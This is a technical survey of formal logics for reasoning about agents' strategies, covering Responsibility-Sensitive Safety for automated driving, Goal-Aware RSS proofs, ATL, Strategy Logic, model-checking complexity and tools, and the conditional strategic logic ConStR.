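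The fifth rule adds some protection when another driver fails to respond properly. The car must then make an evasive manoeuvre, provided one exists that respects its duties to everyone else. To plan the manoeuvre, the car predicts that the other vehicle will keep its present acceleration, or stop if it is slowing down. Protection is not guaranteed if the prediction is wrong or no such manoeuvre exists.

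In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) considers it unrealistic to expect zero accidents, because human drivers won't always follow the rules. He argues that the rules remain useful for assigning liability, because if no collision can occur while everyone complies, a collision means that someone broke the rules.

RSS does not define payoffs, so the proof cannot show that compliance is an equilibrium. A driver who knows that automated cars will give way might well gain by cutting in front of them. A trigger strategy would deter this by punishing the offender, but an RSS car responds to a violation by driving more cautiously and leaves punishment to the courts.

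### How cautious the rules are

Small changes in the assumptions alter the required gap considerably:

| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 62.6 m |
| The rear car never accelerates during its response time | 45.0 m |
| Response time 0.3 s and a = 2 m/s², as in an example Hasuo cites | 34.1 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 67.6 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 87.6 m |

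*ScenePilot* (2026) generates dangerous traffic scenarios for testing. It describes the RSS distances as "intentionally conservative" and treats this as acceptable for cars on the road, but replaces the distances with a variant based on physical limits to find situations that are dangerous yet still escapable.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a larger B makes the assumption about the front driver more reliable but forces the rear car to stay further back and, at the extreme, to treat every moving car as stationary. They want regulators to set the values, with different values for robots and humans and for wet or icy roads. Faster reactions let an automated car drive closer without weakening the proof, but a regulator still has to decide how hard other people may brake, because that value cannot be derived from a proof.

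Another criticism, made in *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), is that RSS states its rules as equations of motion, not in a formal logic, so nobody can derive their logical consequences. The paper recasts the rules in a logic of obligation and permission. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) addresses part of the problem with a proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The proof shows that RSS is safe and optimal along the direction of travel. It also applies to Python code derived from the model, which the researchers ran in simulation to see where the simulated cars' behavior differed from the model.

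### A program logic for moving cars

A car that only avoids collisions may never reach its destination. In 2022 a team led by Hasuo at Japan's National Institute of Informatics extended RSS to manoeuvres with a set destination. The institute announced the extension, Goal-Aware RSS, in *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2022). Goal-Aware RSS builds on Floyd–Hoare logic, a standard method for proving programs correct.

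The basic statement in that logic is a Hoare triple, {A} α {B}, which means that if A holds before program α runs, B holds when α finishes. For example, {x ≥ 1} x := x − 1 {x ≥ 0} is valid. Proof rules combine triples. For instance, {A} α {B} and {B} β {C} together imply {A} α; β {C}, where α; β means running α and then β.

A car must be safe throughout a manoeuvre as well as at the end, because it might hit something on the way. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) therefore uses differential Floyd–Hoare logic, which adds a condition S that must hold throughout, giving a quadruple {A} α {B} : S. The program α must also terminate. For one car following another, A requires a gap larger than d, α describes the worst-case motion of both cars, B requires both to have stopped, and S requires the rear car to stay behind the front one.

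The programs include a command to follow given differential equations for as long as some condition holds. Ramanujam and Simon's induction rule checks that each move preserves a condition, but continuous motion has no next move. The new rule uses derivatives instead, so the prover often doesn't need to solve the equations. It requires two things:

- An invariant, which must hold at the start and whose derivative must show that the motion preserves it.
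- A quantity that falls towards zero at a rate that never drops below some fixed minimum, so that the motion must end. During braking, the car's speed is such a quantity.

Finding the invariant is the difficult part. For the following car, the invariant is that the gap exceeds the safe distance recalculated with the remaining response time. In the earlier example, half a second after the front car brakes, the rear car is travelling at 21.5 m/s and the front car at 16 m/s. Both the gap and the recalculated distance have shrunk from 62.6 m to about 61.3 m. The margin between them stays constant during this phase, as the proof requires.

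### Pulling over in four steps

In the team's main example, a car in lane 1 must stop at a given point on the shoulder, lane 3. Two vehicles occupy lane 2, one behind the other, and a third is in lane 1. The car could avoid every collision and still fail by driving past its stopping point in lane 1. It can merge between the two vehicles in lane 2 or behind both. To merge between them, it may have to speed up, and then it may be going too fast to stop in time.

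The team divides the manoeuvre into four subgoals:

1. Reach a suitable speed and position in lane 1.
2. Change to lane 2.
3. Change to the shoulder.
4. Stop at the target.

For each subgoal they find a response, such as cruising and then braking, and prove what must be true beforehand for it to succeed. They work backwards from the last step. A car entering the shoulder at 20 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop, so it must finish changing to the shoulder at least that far from the target. The earlier steps must then meet this requirement too, which rules out speeding up too much in lane 1.

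The safety condition applies to the car at each step. While changing lanes, the car counts as occupying both lanes and must keep its distance from the vehicles ahead in each. If it merges between two vehicles, it is also responsible for the gap behind it, because its manoeuvre created the danger.

The rule for sequences joins the four proofs into one for the whole manoeuvre. There is one such manoeuvre for each of the two ways of merging, and another rule combines them into a program that chooses one whose starting condition holds, so the car can begin if either condition is true. If the team has overlooked a third way of merging, the program is still safe, but it applies in fewer situations than it could.

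The derivation assumes that other vehicles keep a constant speed. The team says that if they do not, the car may fail to reach its target, but collision avoidance is not at risk. Their logic combines this assumption and the car's own duties into one condition, whereas an LTL specification can make the duties depend explicitly on the assumption.

To use the rule in a car, the team pairs a sophisticated route planner with a simple controller that carries out the proper response. A switch gives the simple controller control whenever the starting condition is about to fail. Only the switch and the simple controller need a proof, so the planner can be a black box. In experiments, the goal-aware rule brought the car safely to its target, while the original RSS rule could leave it stuck in lane 1. This is good evidence from a single scenario that the added goal matters.

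The method takes considerable work because each type of scenario needs its own rule, and in the original project people applied the proof rules by hand, using Mathematica software for the algebra. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends the method to intersections. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) models the pull-over system in Event-B, a language for developing a design in increasingly detailed versions.

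### Standards and research in 2025 and 2026

Industry standards have focused on the assumptions behind safety models rather than on one set of responses. IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2022) defines a minimum set of assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers of these models must consider. A progress report (IEEE, 2021) lists RSS among several models that the working group reviewed. The assumptions described in the report include other road users' braking capabilities and response times, which correspond to constants in the RSS formula.

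In April 2025 the group published IEEE 3321, a step-by-step guide to applying the standard. An amendment, IEEE 2846a, followed in May 2026 and covers more scenarios and types of road user, according to a status report by IEEE (2026). The report lists eight voting companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia but not Mobileye.

Researchers continue to find new uses for the RSS distance. Reimann, Mansion and colleagues use it in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* to express the standard's list of dangerous traffic situations as temporal-logic formulas. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that hand some of their driving functions to outside computers. Communication delays lengthen these cars' response time, and in the example above, an extra tenth of a second would add about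 4 m to the required gap.

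## Strategy Logic: quantifying over other agents' strategies

An RSS car relies on the driver ahead to brake no harder than B, and Ramanujam and Simon's rules bind an agent only while its opponent keeps to π. In both cases the designer fixes one assumption about the other agent and reasons about only one side of the interaction. This is not enough for questions such as whether b has a good response to *every* strategy of a, or whether the strategies of a and b are good responses to each other. To express these questions, a formula needs variables that stand for strategies, as variables in algebra stand for numbers.

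### What a coalition can ensure

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997, describes games in which all agents act at once and their combined actions determine the next state. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F goal means that the agents in the coalition A have strategies that lead to the goal whatever the other agents do. ATL allows one temporal operator after each coalition, while its extension ATL∗ allows any LTL formula there. Model checking takes polynomial time for ATL but is 2EXPTIME-complete for ATL∗.

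The coalition operator contains two quantifiers in a fixed order. It states that there are strategies for A such that, for all behaviour of the others, the goal holds. Negation reverses the order. The formula ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩¬φ means that a cannot prevent φ. If a and b are the only agents, this is equivalent to saying that for every strategy of a, there is a strategy of b that makes φ true. ATL∗ can therefore express this simple pattern, but it cannot refer to a particular strategy of a and specify what b could do against it, because no expression in the language stands for a strategy.

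*A Logic for Strategic Reasoning* (van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge, 2005) gives an example of a conditional ability that ATL cannot express. A cargo and a rocket with an empty tank are in London, and the cargo should get to Paris. Agent 1 can load the cargo, unload it or fly the rocket, agent 2 can unload or fly, and agent 3 can load or refuel. If some agents load while others unload, the larger group prevails, and a tie leaves the cargo where it is. Agents 2 and 3 cannot ensure delivery, because agent 1 can choose "unload" in every round and cancel each of agent 3's attempts to load. But if agent 1 does nothing, agent 3 can load the cargo and fill the tank, after which agent 2 can fly to Paris and unload. ATL can express that agents 2 and 3 cannot deliver the cargo and that all three together can, but it has no formula for "if agent 1 does nothing, agents 2 and 3 can deliver it".

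### Supposing that an agent commits to a strategy

Van der Hoek and colleagues add such a formula and call the resulting logic CATL, for "counterfactual ATL" or "commitment ATL". Their operator C₁(σ, φ) means "if agent 1 committed to strategy σ, φ would hold", where σ is the name of a strategy. The rocket example becomes

C₁(do nothing, ⟨⟨2, 3⟩⟩F cargo in Paris).

To evaluate the new operator, the model checker deletes every transition in which agent 1 departs from σ, then checks φ in what remains. The deletion takes one pass through the model, so the total time still grows only with the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula. The "if" of classical logic would not work here, because it makes the statement true whenever agent 1 departs from σ.

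CATL can also define a best response. For a one-round game, van der Hoek and colleagues label each outcome with facts such as "a gets at least 3". A strategy of a is a best response to a strategy of b if it secures every payoff that a could secure once b has committed to that strategy. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

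Because commitments in CATL are irrevocable, an agent that will be able to choose between living and dying in the next round loses that choice under either commitment. "The agent can bring about φ" is therefore not always equivalent to "φ holds under one of the agent's possible commitments".

A more serious limit is that every strategy needs its own name, so a claim about all of an agent's strategies becomes a conjunction with one part for each. Even memoryless strategies, which depend only on the current state, number 1,048,576 for an agent with two actions in each of 20 states. If play goes on forever, there are infinitely many strategies that use the whole history, and no finite conjunction can cover them.

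### Strategies as variables

Strategy Logic replaces names with variables. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Henzinger and Nir Piterman introduced it in 2007 for two agents who take turns, and Fabio Mogavero, Aniello Murano and Moshe Vardi generalized it in 2010 to any number of agents acting simultaneously. Knight and Maubert (2019), in *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic*, give its grammar in one line:

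φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | Xφ | φ U φ | ∃x φ | (a, x)φ.

The first five forms are LTL. ∃x means "there is a strategy x such that", and ∀x means "for every strategy x" and abbreviates ¬∃x¬. The papers usually write these quantifiers as ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ and ⟦x⟧. The binding (a, x) makes agent a play strategy x. A temporal operator may appear only where every agent has a strategy, because the strategies together determine exactly one run. As the evaluation moves along that run, each strategy's choices can still depend on what happened earlier.

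The standard claim about responses is now

∀x ∃y (a, x)(b, y) φ.

The formula ∀x ∃y (a, x)(b, y) φ means that for every strategy x there is a strategy y such that φ holds if a plays x and b plays y. Exchanging the quantifiers gives ∃y ∀x (a, x)(b, y) φ, which means that b has a strategy y that achieves φ whatever strategy a plays. In ATL, this is ⟨⟨b⟩⟩φ.

Strategies and agents are separate in this language, so two agents can share a strategy. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2017), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, give the example

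∃x ∀y (a, x)(b, x)(c, y) G ¬fail,

which says that a and b have a *common* strategy that avoids failure whatever c does. A designer who installs the same program in two machines would need such a formula. The 2007 version of the logic could not express it.

A formula can also describe the same pair of strategies in several situations at once, which a Nash equilibrium requires. Let α be a's goal and β be b's goal, both written in LTL. An equilibrium exists if

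∃x ∃y ∀z ( [(a, z)(b, y)α → (a, x)(b, y)α] ∧ [(a, x)(b, z)β → (a, x)(b, y)β] ).

The formula means that there are strategies x and y such that, for every alternative z, if agent a reaches its goal by playing z against y, it also does so by playing x, and if agent b reaches its goal by playing z against x, it also does so by playing y. The variable y must stand for the same strategy throughout. ATL∗ cannot ensure this, because each coalition operator quantifies over strategies anew. Each goal is either reached or not, so the formula does not represent discounted payoffs.

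The same device can say that a strategy is conditional. No LTL formula can separate two grim triggers from two unconditional cooperators, whose runs are identical. Let "a defected" hold in the states that a's defection leads to, since Strategy Logic has no direct way to mention actions. Then x is conditional if

∃y ∃z ( (a, x)(b, y) G ¬(a defected) ∧ (a, x)(b, z) F (a defected) ),

which means that x always cooperates against one opponent and at some point defects against another. Grim trigger satisfies this and unconditional cooperation does not.

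Strategy Logic has no names for individual strategies, but a specification can take their place. Let ψ be an LTL specification for a. A strategy x conforms to ψ if ∀z (a, x)(b, z)ψ holds. The claim "if a keeps to ψ, then b can achieve φ" becomes

∀x ( [∀z (a, x)(b, z)ψ] → [∃y (a, x)(b, y)φ] ).

This looks like the sentence that ATL could not express. Whether b can make any use of it is less clear.

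### A response that no agent can carry out

Suppose a and b each choose heads or tails at the same moment, and b wants the choices to match. The formula

∀x ∃y (a, x)(b, y) X match

is true. If x opens with heads, take a y that opens with heads, and if x opens with tails, take one that opens with tails. Nevertheless, b has no way to make sure of a match. The response that makes the formula true is "play heads if a is about to play heads", and b has to move before it can see what a does. The formula with the quantifiers exchanged, ∃y ∀x (a, x)(b, y) X match, is false, because any fixed opening by b meets some strategy of a that opens with the other side.

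With two agents, the true formula is equivalent to ATL's ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩X ¬match, which means only that a cannot force a mismatch. It is easy to misread as a claim that b can force a match, but in this game neither agent can force the outcome it wants.

The strategy y is a function from histories to actions, so a single strategy can respond to everything that b has observed. The order ∃y ∀x is therefore enough to describe tit-for-tat or any other conditional strategy based on past moves. Moving ∃y behind ∀x only adds knowledge of what a is going to do. If a moved first in the matching game and b could see the move, the strategy "copy a" would make the formula true in either order. For two agents who take turns and see every move, the two orders agree for every LTL goal, a result known as determinacy. The problem therefore arises in Strategy Logic's simultaneous games but not in the turn-based arenas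 of Ramanujam and Simon.

Conditional claims about specifications have the same weakness. Let the matching game repeat forever, and let ψ require a to repeat its first choice in every round. For each strategy that conforms to ψ, b has a strategy that matches it in all rounds, so the formula at the end of the previous subsection is true if φ means "always match". But b doesn't know which conforming strategy a has adopted. The version that b can act on puts the response first:

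∃y ∀x ( [∀z (a, x)(b, z)ψ] → (a, x)(b, y)φ ).

This is false for "always match" but true for "match from the second round on", because b can copy a's previous choice. Ramanujam and Simon's algorithm solves the same problem when it searches for a single strategy that works against every opponent conforming to π.

Restricting agents to uniform strategies, as Duijf and Broersen do, does not remove the problem, because "always heads" and "always tails" are both uniform and b still cannot choose correctly between them. The restriction solves a separate problem by ruling out strategies that depend on hidden facts about the state, which could otherwise satisfy ∃y. Most logics build the restriction into the meaning of the quantifier. Knight and Maubert instead leave the quantifier unrestricted and add operators for knowledge, for the actions just taken and for releasing an agent from its strategy.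 These operators make it possible to write the uniformity requirement in the formula itself.

### What a response may depend on

Logicians study such dependences by replacing "for every x there is a y" with a function that takes each x to a suitable y, a step called Skolemization. When x and y are strategies, Mogavero and colleagues call these functions dependence maps. In the matching game, the map needs to use only x's opening move. In general, b's first action may depend on anything in x, including what a would do after histories that never occur.

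The prisoner's dilemma supplies a natural case. Consider the claim that, for every strategy x of a, b has a strategy y that opens by cooperating exactly if x would punish a defection in the first round:

∀x ∃y ∀z ( (a, x)(b, z) X (b defected) → [ (a, x)(b, y) X ¬(b defected) ↔ (a, x)(b, z) X X (a defected) ] ).

Here z stands for any strategy of b that opens with a defection, and the formula compares y's opening with a's reply to z. The formula is true because b's opening can be chosen to fit whatever x would do. But when b cooperates, the defection that would have triggered the punishment never happens. b's opening then depends on a branch of x that is never played, and b could learn about that branch only by reading a's strategy. Deterrence is supposed to work this way, and the example shows how much information about the other agent can be left implicit in the notation.

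One-Goal Strategy Logic, or SL[1G], is a smaller language that excludes such cases. An SL[1G] formula lists its quantifiers, binds every agent once, and then states a single temporal goal, which may contain further formulas of the same kind. The claim ∀x ∃y (a, x)(b, y) φ belongs to the fragment if φ is an LTL formula, but the deterrence formula does not, because it compares runs with different bindings. Mogavero and colleagues rely on a property of SL[1G] that they call behavioral, which means that choosing the strategy y requires only the values of x on the histories of interest. An algorithm can then build y one action at a time instead of considering entire strategies.

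Even with this property, some responses are not executable. SL[1G] removes dependence on hypothetical branches, but the matching formula belongs to SL[1G] and is true, and b's response must still depend on a move that a makes at the same moment, which b cannot see. A designer who needs a strategy that b can run should therefore still put ∃y before ∀x, or give b a later turn in the model.

The order of quantifiers can also show which agents know other agents' strategies. Mogavero and colleagues point out that SL[1G] can describe coalitions in which only some members know the opponents' strategies. In ∃y ∀x ∃z (a, x)(b, y)(c, z)φ, for example, b must choose a strategy without knowing a's, while c may adapt to a's strategy. Neither ATL∗ nor the 2007 version of Strategy Logic can express this.

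### The cost of checking

Model checking for full Strategy Logic is decidable but non-elementary, meaning that no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds the resources it needs. A formula with k switches between ∀ and ∃ may require memory that grows as a tower of k exponentials. Starting from n = 2, applying 2ⁿ three times gives 65,536, and applying it a fourth time gives a number with 19,729 digits.

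Model checking for SL[1G] is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as for ATL∗, although SL[1G] is strictly more expressive. SL[1G] and full SL differ even more on satisfiability, which asks whether any system makes a formula true. Mogavero and colleagues prove that satisfiability is also 2EXPTIME-complete for SL[1G] but undecidable for full SL. A designer who wants to know whether a set of requirements is consistent before building anything is therefore guaranteed an answer only if the requirements are written in SL[1G].

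Mogavero, Murano and Sauro (2014), in *Strategy Games*, describe two larger fragments that allow several goals. Model checking is again 2EXPTIME-complete for both. SL[CG] joins goals only by "and", and SL[DG] only by "or". SL[CG] covers the formula above for a conditional strategy, which joins two goals by "and". The formula for a Nash equilibrium fits neither fragment as written, because each "if … then" amounts to an "or" and these are joined by "and".

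These results assume that every agent sees the whole state. If agents have imperfect information but remember everything they have observed, even the question of what a coalition can achieve is undecidable. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, note that this holds even when the system itself involves no chance. They avoid the problem by limiting each agent's memory to an automaton with a fixed number of states, like Rubinstein's machines. Such automata can represent more strategies than a record of the last few observations can.

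Restricting agents to memoryless strategies also makes the problem decidable, and many verification tools do this. The complexity then depends heavily on how the designer describes the system. Most complexity results measure the input by its number of states, but a real model checker receives a compact description. A system with 30 yes-or-no variables can have over a billion states, although its description may fit on a page. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, October 2026) determines how compact descriptions affect the complexity for uniform memoryless strategies. In its results, SLK means Strategy Logic with operators for knowledge.

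| Logic | Input lists every state | Input is a compact description |
|---|---|---|
| ATL | Δ₂ᴾ | Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete |
| ATL∗ | PSPACE | Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete |
| SLK | PSPACE-complete | AEXP(poly)-complete |

The class Pᴺᴱˣᴾ contains the problems a computer could solve in polynomial time if it got instant answers to questions of the form "is there an exponentially long solution that passes an exponentially long check?". The result for ATL and ATL∗ corrects an earlier claim that the problem was in NEXP, the class of such questions themselves. AEXP(poly) allows exponential time and a polynomial number of switches between guessing a solution and checking all possible replies. These switches correspond to the quantifiers over strategies.

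The complexity is high partly because a strategy, written as a table with one action per state, can be exponentially longer than the description of the system. He and colleagues use this in their hardness proof to encode logical functions as agents. Each such agent sees the values of certain variables and answers yes or no, so its uniform strategy is a function of those variables alone. Limiting what an agent observes therefore restricts what its strategy can depend on, as limits on dependence do in Strategy Logic.

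They also identify a problem in translating ATL into a logic of memoryless strategies. The semantics of memoryless ATL usually requires only the coalition's strategies to be memoryless, and its opponents may do anything. A Strategy Logic formula that quantifies over all memoryless strategies for the opponents therefore tests the coalition against fewer opponents, and a strategy could pass this test and still lose to an opponent that remembers the past. They solve the problem by letting formulas bind only some of the agents to strategies and then considering every run that remains possible. This addition does not raise the complexity.

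### Model checkers in practice

The 2014 tool MCMAS-SLK checks SLK formulas on compactly described systems, with uniform memoryless strategies. A related tool, MCMAS-SL[1G], handles the one-goal fragment, which includes ATL∗. *ATL∗AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a dedicated ATL∗ tool and compares it with MCMAS-SL[1G] on a scheduling problem in which several processes compete for a shared resource. The formula is true if each process can ensure that it never waits forever, whatever the others do.

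| Processes | States | ATL∗AS | MCMAS-SL[1G] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.94 s | 0.15 s |
| 3 | 21 | 1.63 s | 3.96 s |
| 4 | 49 | 3.17 s | 234 s |
| 5 | 113 | 6.85 s | 4,339 s |
| 6 | 257 | 21.4 s | 60,851 s |

With six processes, the older tool takes almost 17 hours on a system with only 257 states. The new tool is about 2,800 times faster on that system. This is somewhat less than the "four orders of magnitude" in the paper, but still enough to determine whether anyone would use the tool. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli attribute the improvement to smaller automata, a better algorithm for solving games and the simpler logic.

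ATL∗AS turns the formula into an automaton and combines it with the system to form a game between the coalition and everyone else. It splits each simultaneous round into two turns, with the coalition choosing first and the others choosing after seeing its move. In the matching game, b would have to choose heads or tails before a answers, so b loses. This gives the opponents extra information, but it is correct for a claim that must hold against every choice they could make.

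Runs that end after a finite number of steps are much easier to check. On a test system made of counters, ATL∗AS handled over 3 million states in less than an hour and a half, while a version that lists the states one by one needed more than 27 hours for half a million. Long formulas were still a problem, even in a small system of about 1,000 states. Running time rose exponentially once a nested formula had 12 or more parts, and with 19 parts every program the tool uses to build automata ran out of resources.

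The same paper applies the tool to a computer network in which two defenders with a shared budget protect five servers against an attacker. It finds the smallest budget with which the defenders can guarantee that no breach of confidentiality lasts beyond ten steps. They need between 10 and 14 units, depending on how they translate warning signs into suspicion. Real defenders see only part of what the attacker does, which would make the problem undecidable if they had perfect memory. The model approximates this limited view by making some defensive actions available only when suspicion is high enough. However, a strategy may still use the full state to choose among the available actions, so the computed budgets could be too low for defenders who must act on warning signs alone.

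A language model can help search for a strategy. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (June 2026), Aruta, Malvone and colleagues tested this on natural strategies, the short ordered lists of conditions and actions that VITAMIN checked in earlier work. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with their permitted complexity k, and existing tools search through them one by one. In the new approach, the language model Qwen3-32B receives the system, the coalition, its goal and k, and proposes a list for each agent in the coalition. VITAMIN then checks that the lists are well formed, stay within k and achieve the goal whatever the other agents do. If they fail, the language model gets an explanation and tries again.

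The language model had no training specific to this task. It relies on its general training and one prompt, which was refined on 200 instances. Only the model checker provides a guarantee, and only for the strategies it accepts. If the language model finds no winning strategy, one may still exist, unless a separate ATL check shows that the goal is impossible even with strategies of unlimited complexity.

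The system gave the right result in 92% of 1,411 test instances. In 41 of the others, the language model proposed a strategy that failed the check, and in 72 it produced none although the ATL check indicated that one might exist. Some of those 72 may not be errors, since every winning strategy could exceed the permitted complexity. However, the figures exclude 51 instances in which the model's output was cut off or unreadable. Counting these as failures would lower the success rate to about 89%.

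The largest configuration that Aruta and colleagues report had 50 states, a coalition of 11 agents and k = 100, and took about 200 seconds. The existing tool NatSTV timed out at 14 states with 3 agents. However, the two tools mostly ran on different configurations, and at 6 states NatSTV took less than a second while the new system took about 70 seconds, so the comparison does not establish a general speed-up. The task is also narrower than the problems Strategy Logic can express. Each strategy must succeed against every possible behaviour of the agents outside the coalition, so the search never has to produce a separate response to each strategy they might adopt.

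## Reasoning from another agent's goal to one's own action

An agent often knows another agent's goal but not how the other agent will pursue it. Suppose Alice is coming to campus to meet her supervisor, Carl, and Bob wants to run into her. Alice could meet Carl in his office, the library or the café. An ATL formula can express the claim that Bob can meet Alice whatever she does, but that claim is probably false. However, Bob knows that Alice will act to meet Carl, and that may be enough for him to plan on. Goranko and Ju (2021) use this example in *A Logic for Conditional Local Strategic Reasoning* to introduce ConStR, a logic whose conditions refer to the other agent's goal. Later work shortens the name to CSR.

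### Three conditional abilities

ConStR uses the same simultaneous games as ATL. If only some agents have fixed their actions, several next states may still be possible. Here, an action *secures* a fact if the fact holds in all of those states.

ConStR extends Coalition Logic, which Marc Pauly introduced in 2001 and which corresponds to the one-round part of ATL. In Coalition Logic, the formula [B]ψ means that B has an action that secures ψ. ConStR adds three operators. In the table, φ is A's goal, ψ is B's goal, x ranges over A's actions, and y ranges over B's actions.

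| Operator | Kind of ability | True if |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨A⟩c(φ; ⟨B⟩ψ) | Cooperative | ∃x (x secures φ, and ∃y (x and y together secure ψ)) |
| [A]β(φ; ⟨B⟩ψ) | Reactive | ∀x (if x secures φ, then ∃y (x and y together secure ψ)) |
| [A]α(φ; ⟨B⟩ψ) | Proactive | ∃y ∀x (if x secures φ, then x and y together secure ψ) |

A and B can also be coalitions. Agents in both keep the action they chose as members of A, and x and y together must secure ψ whatever any remaining agents do.

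The reactive and proactive operators differ in the order of their quantifiers, like the two formulas for the matching game in Strategy Logic. Bob has a reactive ability if Carl tells him where the meeting is, because he can then go to the right place. He has a proactive ability if all three places are in one building with a single entrance, because he can wait at the entrance without knowing which place Alice has chosen.

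ConStR has no operator for knowledge, so a designer who relies on a reactive formula has to make sure separately that B will learn A's choice in time.

### One card, or a card for each case

Li and Ju (2024), in *Completeness of two fragments of a logic for conditional strategic reasoning*, illustrate the operators with a card game. Alice and Bob hold three cards each, with two numbers on every card, and both show one card at the same moment. The higher first number wins one contest and the higher second number wins another. Alice wants to win the first contest and Bob the second. One of the deals is:

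| Alice's cards | Bob's cards |
|---|---|
| (5, 3) | (4, 4) |
| (7, 2) | (3, 3) |
| (1, 8) | (2, 2) |

Bob cannot be sure of winning, because none of his cards beats Alice's 8. Alice can be sure of winning her contest only with (5, 3) or (7, 2), whose first numbers exceed all of Bob's. Li and Ju have Bob answer (5, 3) with (4, 4), and (7, 2) with (3, 3), and he wins his contest both times. He therefore has a winning card for each card that secures Alice's goal, so the reactive formula is true.

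Bob would have to know which card Alice is about to show to choose between those two answers, but in this deal (4, 4) beats both of her cards. The proactive formula is therefore also true, and Bob needs to know only Alice's goal and which of her cards secure it. The same happens in every deal, because Bob's card with the highest second number beats anything his other cards can beat. The card game illustrates the two readings well, but it cannot produce a case in which one is true and the other false.

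Suppose the rules change slightly, so that Bob wins the second contest only if his second number is exactly one higher than Alice's. Then (4, 4) beats only (5, 3), and (3, 3) beats only (7, 2). Bob can still beat either of Alice's cards, but no single card beats both, so knowing her goal is no longer enough for him to choose a winning card.

### Evaluating the operators on a table

Goranko and Ju separate the two readings with a game in which agent a has three actions and agent b has two. Each cell lists the facts that hold afterwards. Agent a's goal is p and agent b's goal is q.

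| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | p | p, q |
| a₂ | p, q | p |
| a₃ | p | neither |

Agent a can secure p with a₁ or a₂, but not with a₃.

| Formula | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| [b]q | False | q never holds after a₃ |
| ⟨a⟩c(p; ⟨b⟩q) | True | a can play a₁, and b can add b₂ |
| [a]β(p; ⟨b⟩q) | True | b₂ answers a₁, and b₁ answers a₂ |
| [a]α(p; ⟨b⟩q) | False | b₁ fails against a₁, and b₂ fails against a₂ |

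If the two outcomes in the a₂ row are swapped, b₂ succeeds against both a₁ and a₂, and the proactive formula becomes true. Agent b still has no unconditional ability, because a₃ remains available. If instead q never holds after a₂, only the cooperative formula is true, and b depends on a's willingness to choose a₁.

A proactive ability implies a reactive one. A reactive ability implies a cooperative one only if A can secure its goal φ. If A can't, no action secures φ, so the reactive and proactive formulas are vacuously true.

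This happens easily in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose agent a's goal is a payoff of at least 3. Neither action guarantees it, since cooperating may yield 0 and defecting may yield 1. Both conditional formulas are then true for any goal of b's, even an impossible one. A designer should therefore check [A]φ before relying on either formula.

The rule "cooperate if the other agent will cooperate" works better if φ is "a cooperates", which a can secure by cooperating. Agent b can then secure a payoff of 3 for both agents, so the proactive formula is true for that goal. But under the same condition, b can also secure 5 for itself by defecting. ConStR describes what b can do, so a strategy specification still has to prescribe which option b should choose.

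### What the operators add to Coalition Logic

If B is the empty coalition, the formula [a]β(p; ⟨∅⟩q) means that every action by which a secures p also secures q. Bob could use such a formula if he were sitting in the café and wondering whether Alice's plans would bring her there. Goranko and Ju show that Coalition Logic cannot express it, using two games that differ in one row:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | In which game |
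|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | p, q | p, q | p, q | Both |
| a₂ | p, q | p | q | Both |
| a₃ | p, q | p | p, q | Second only |

In the first game, only a₁ secures p, and it also secures q, so the formula is true. In the second game, a₃ secures p without securing q, so the formula is false. Every Coalition Logic formula has the same value in both games, because Coalition Logic describes only what agents can secure, and a could already secure both facts with a₁. But a₃ matters for predicting what a will do, because a has no reason to avoid a₃ if it cares only about p.

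The proof uses bisimulation, a relation that pairs two states if they have the same facts and the agents' actions at each state can be matched by actions with corresponding outcomes at the other. Coalition Logic and ATL∗ cannot distinguish states paired by the standard version of this relation. Goranko and Ju find paired states that each of their three operators can distinguish, so neither logic can express any of these operators.

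They also define a stricter bisimulation for ConStR, which matches A's actions and B's actions in the nested order in which the operators use them. States paired in this way satisfy the same ConStR formulas, and the converse also holds in finite models. A designer can therefore replace a model with a smaller one that is bisimilar in this stricter sense without changing the value of any ConStR formula.

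### Proofs and open questions

Goranko and Ju give axioms for ConStR and prove them sound, meaning that they hold in every game. Only one of the axioms distinguishes the proactive operator from the reactive one:

[A ∪ C]α(φ; ⟨B⟩ψ) → [A]α(φ; ⟨B⟩ψ).

If B has one action that works against all the relevant joint actions of A and C, that action also works when only A is pursuing φ. The corresponding claim for the reactive operator is false. Suppose a has only one action, p always holds, and q holds exactly if b and a third agent c make matching choices. Agent b can guarantee q when responding to a and c together, because it can match c's choice, but not when responding to a alone, because a's action carries no information about what c will do.

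According to Li and Ju, it was still an open question in 2024 whether the axioms are also complete for the whole logic. They prove completeness for two fragments that contain only the cooperative operator. The *ability fragment* uses this operator without negating it. The *liability fragment* uses its dual, which can express that every action by which A secures its goal prevents B from securing B's. In both fragments, they reduce the validity of a formula to that of formulas with fewer nested operators, until only propositional logic remains. This also gives an algorithm for deciding validity.

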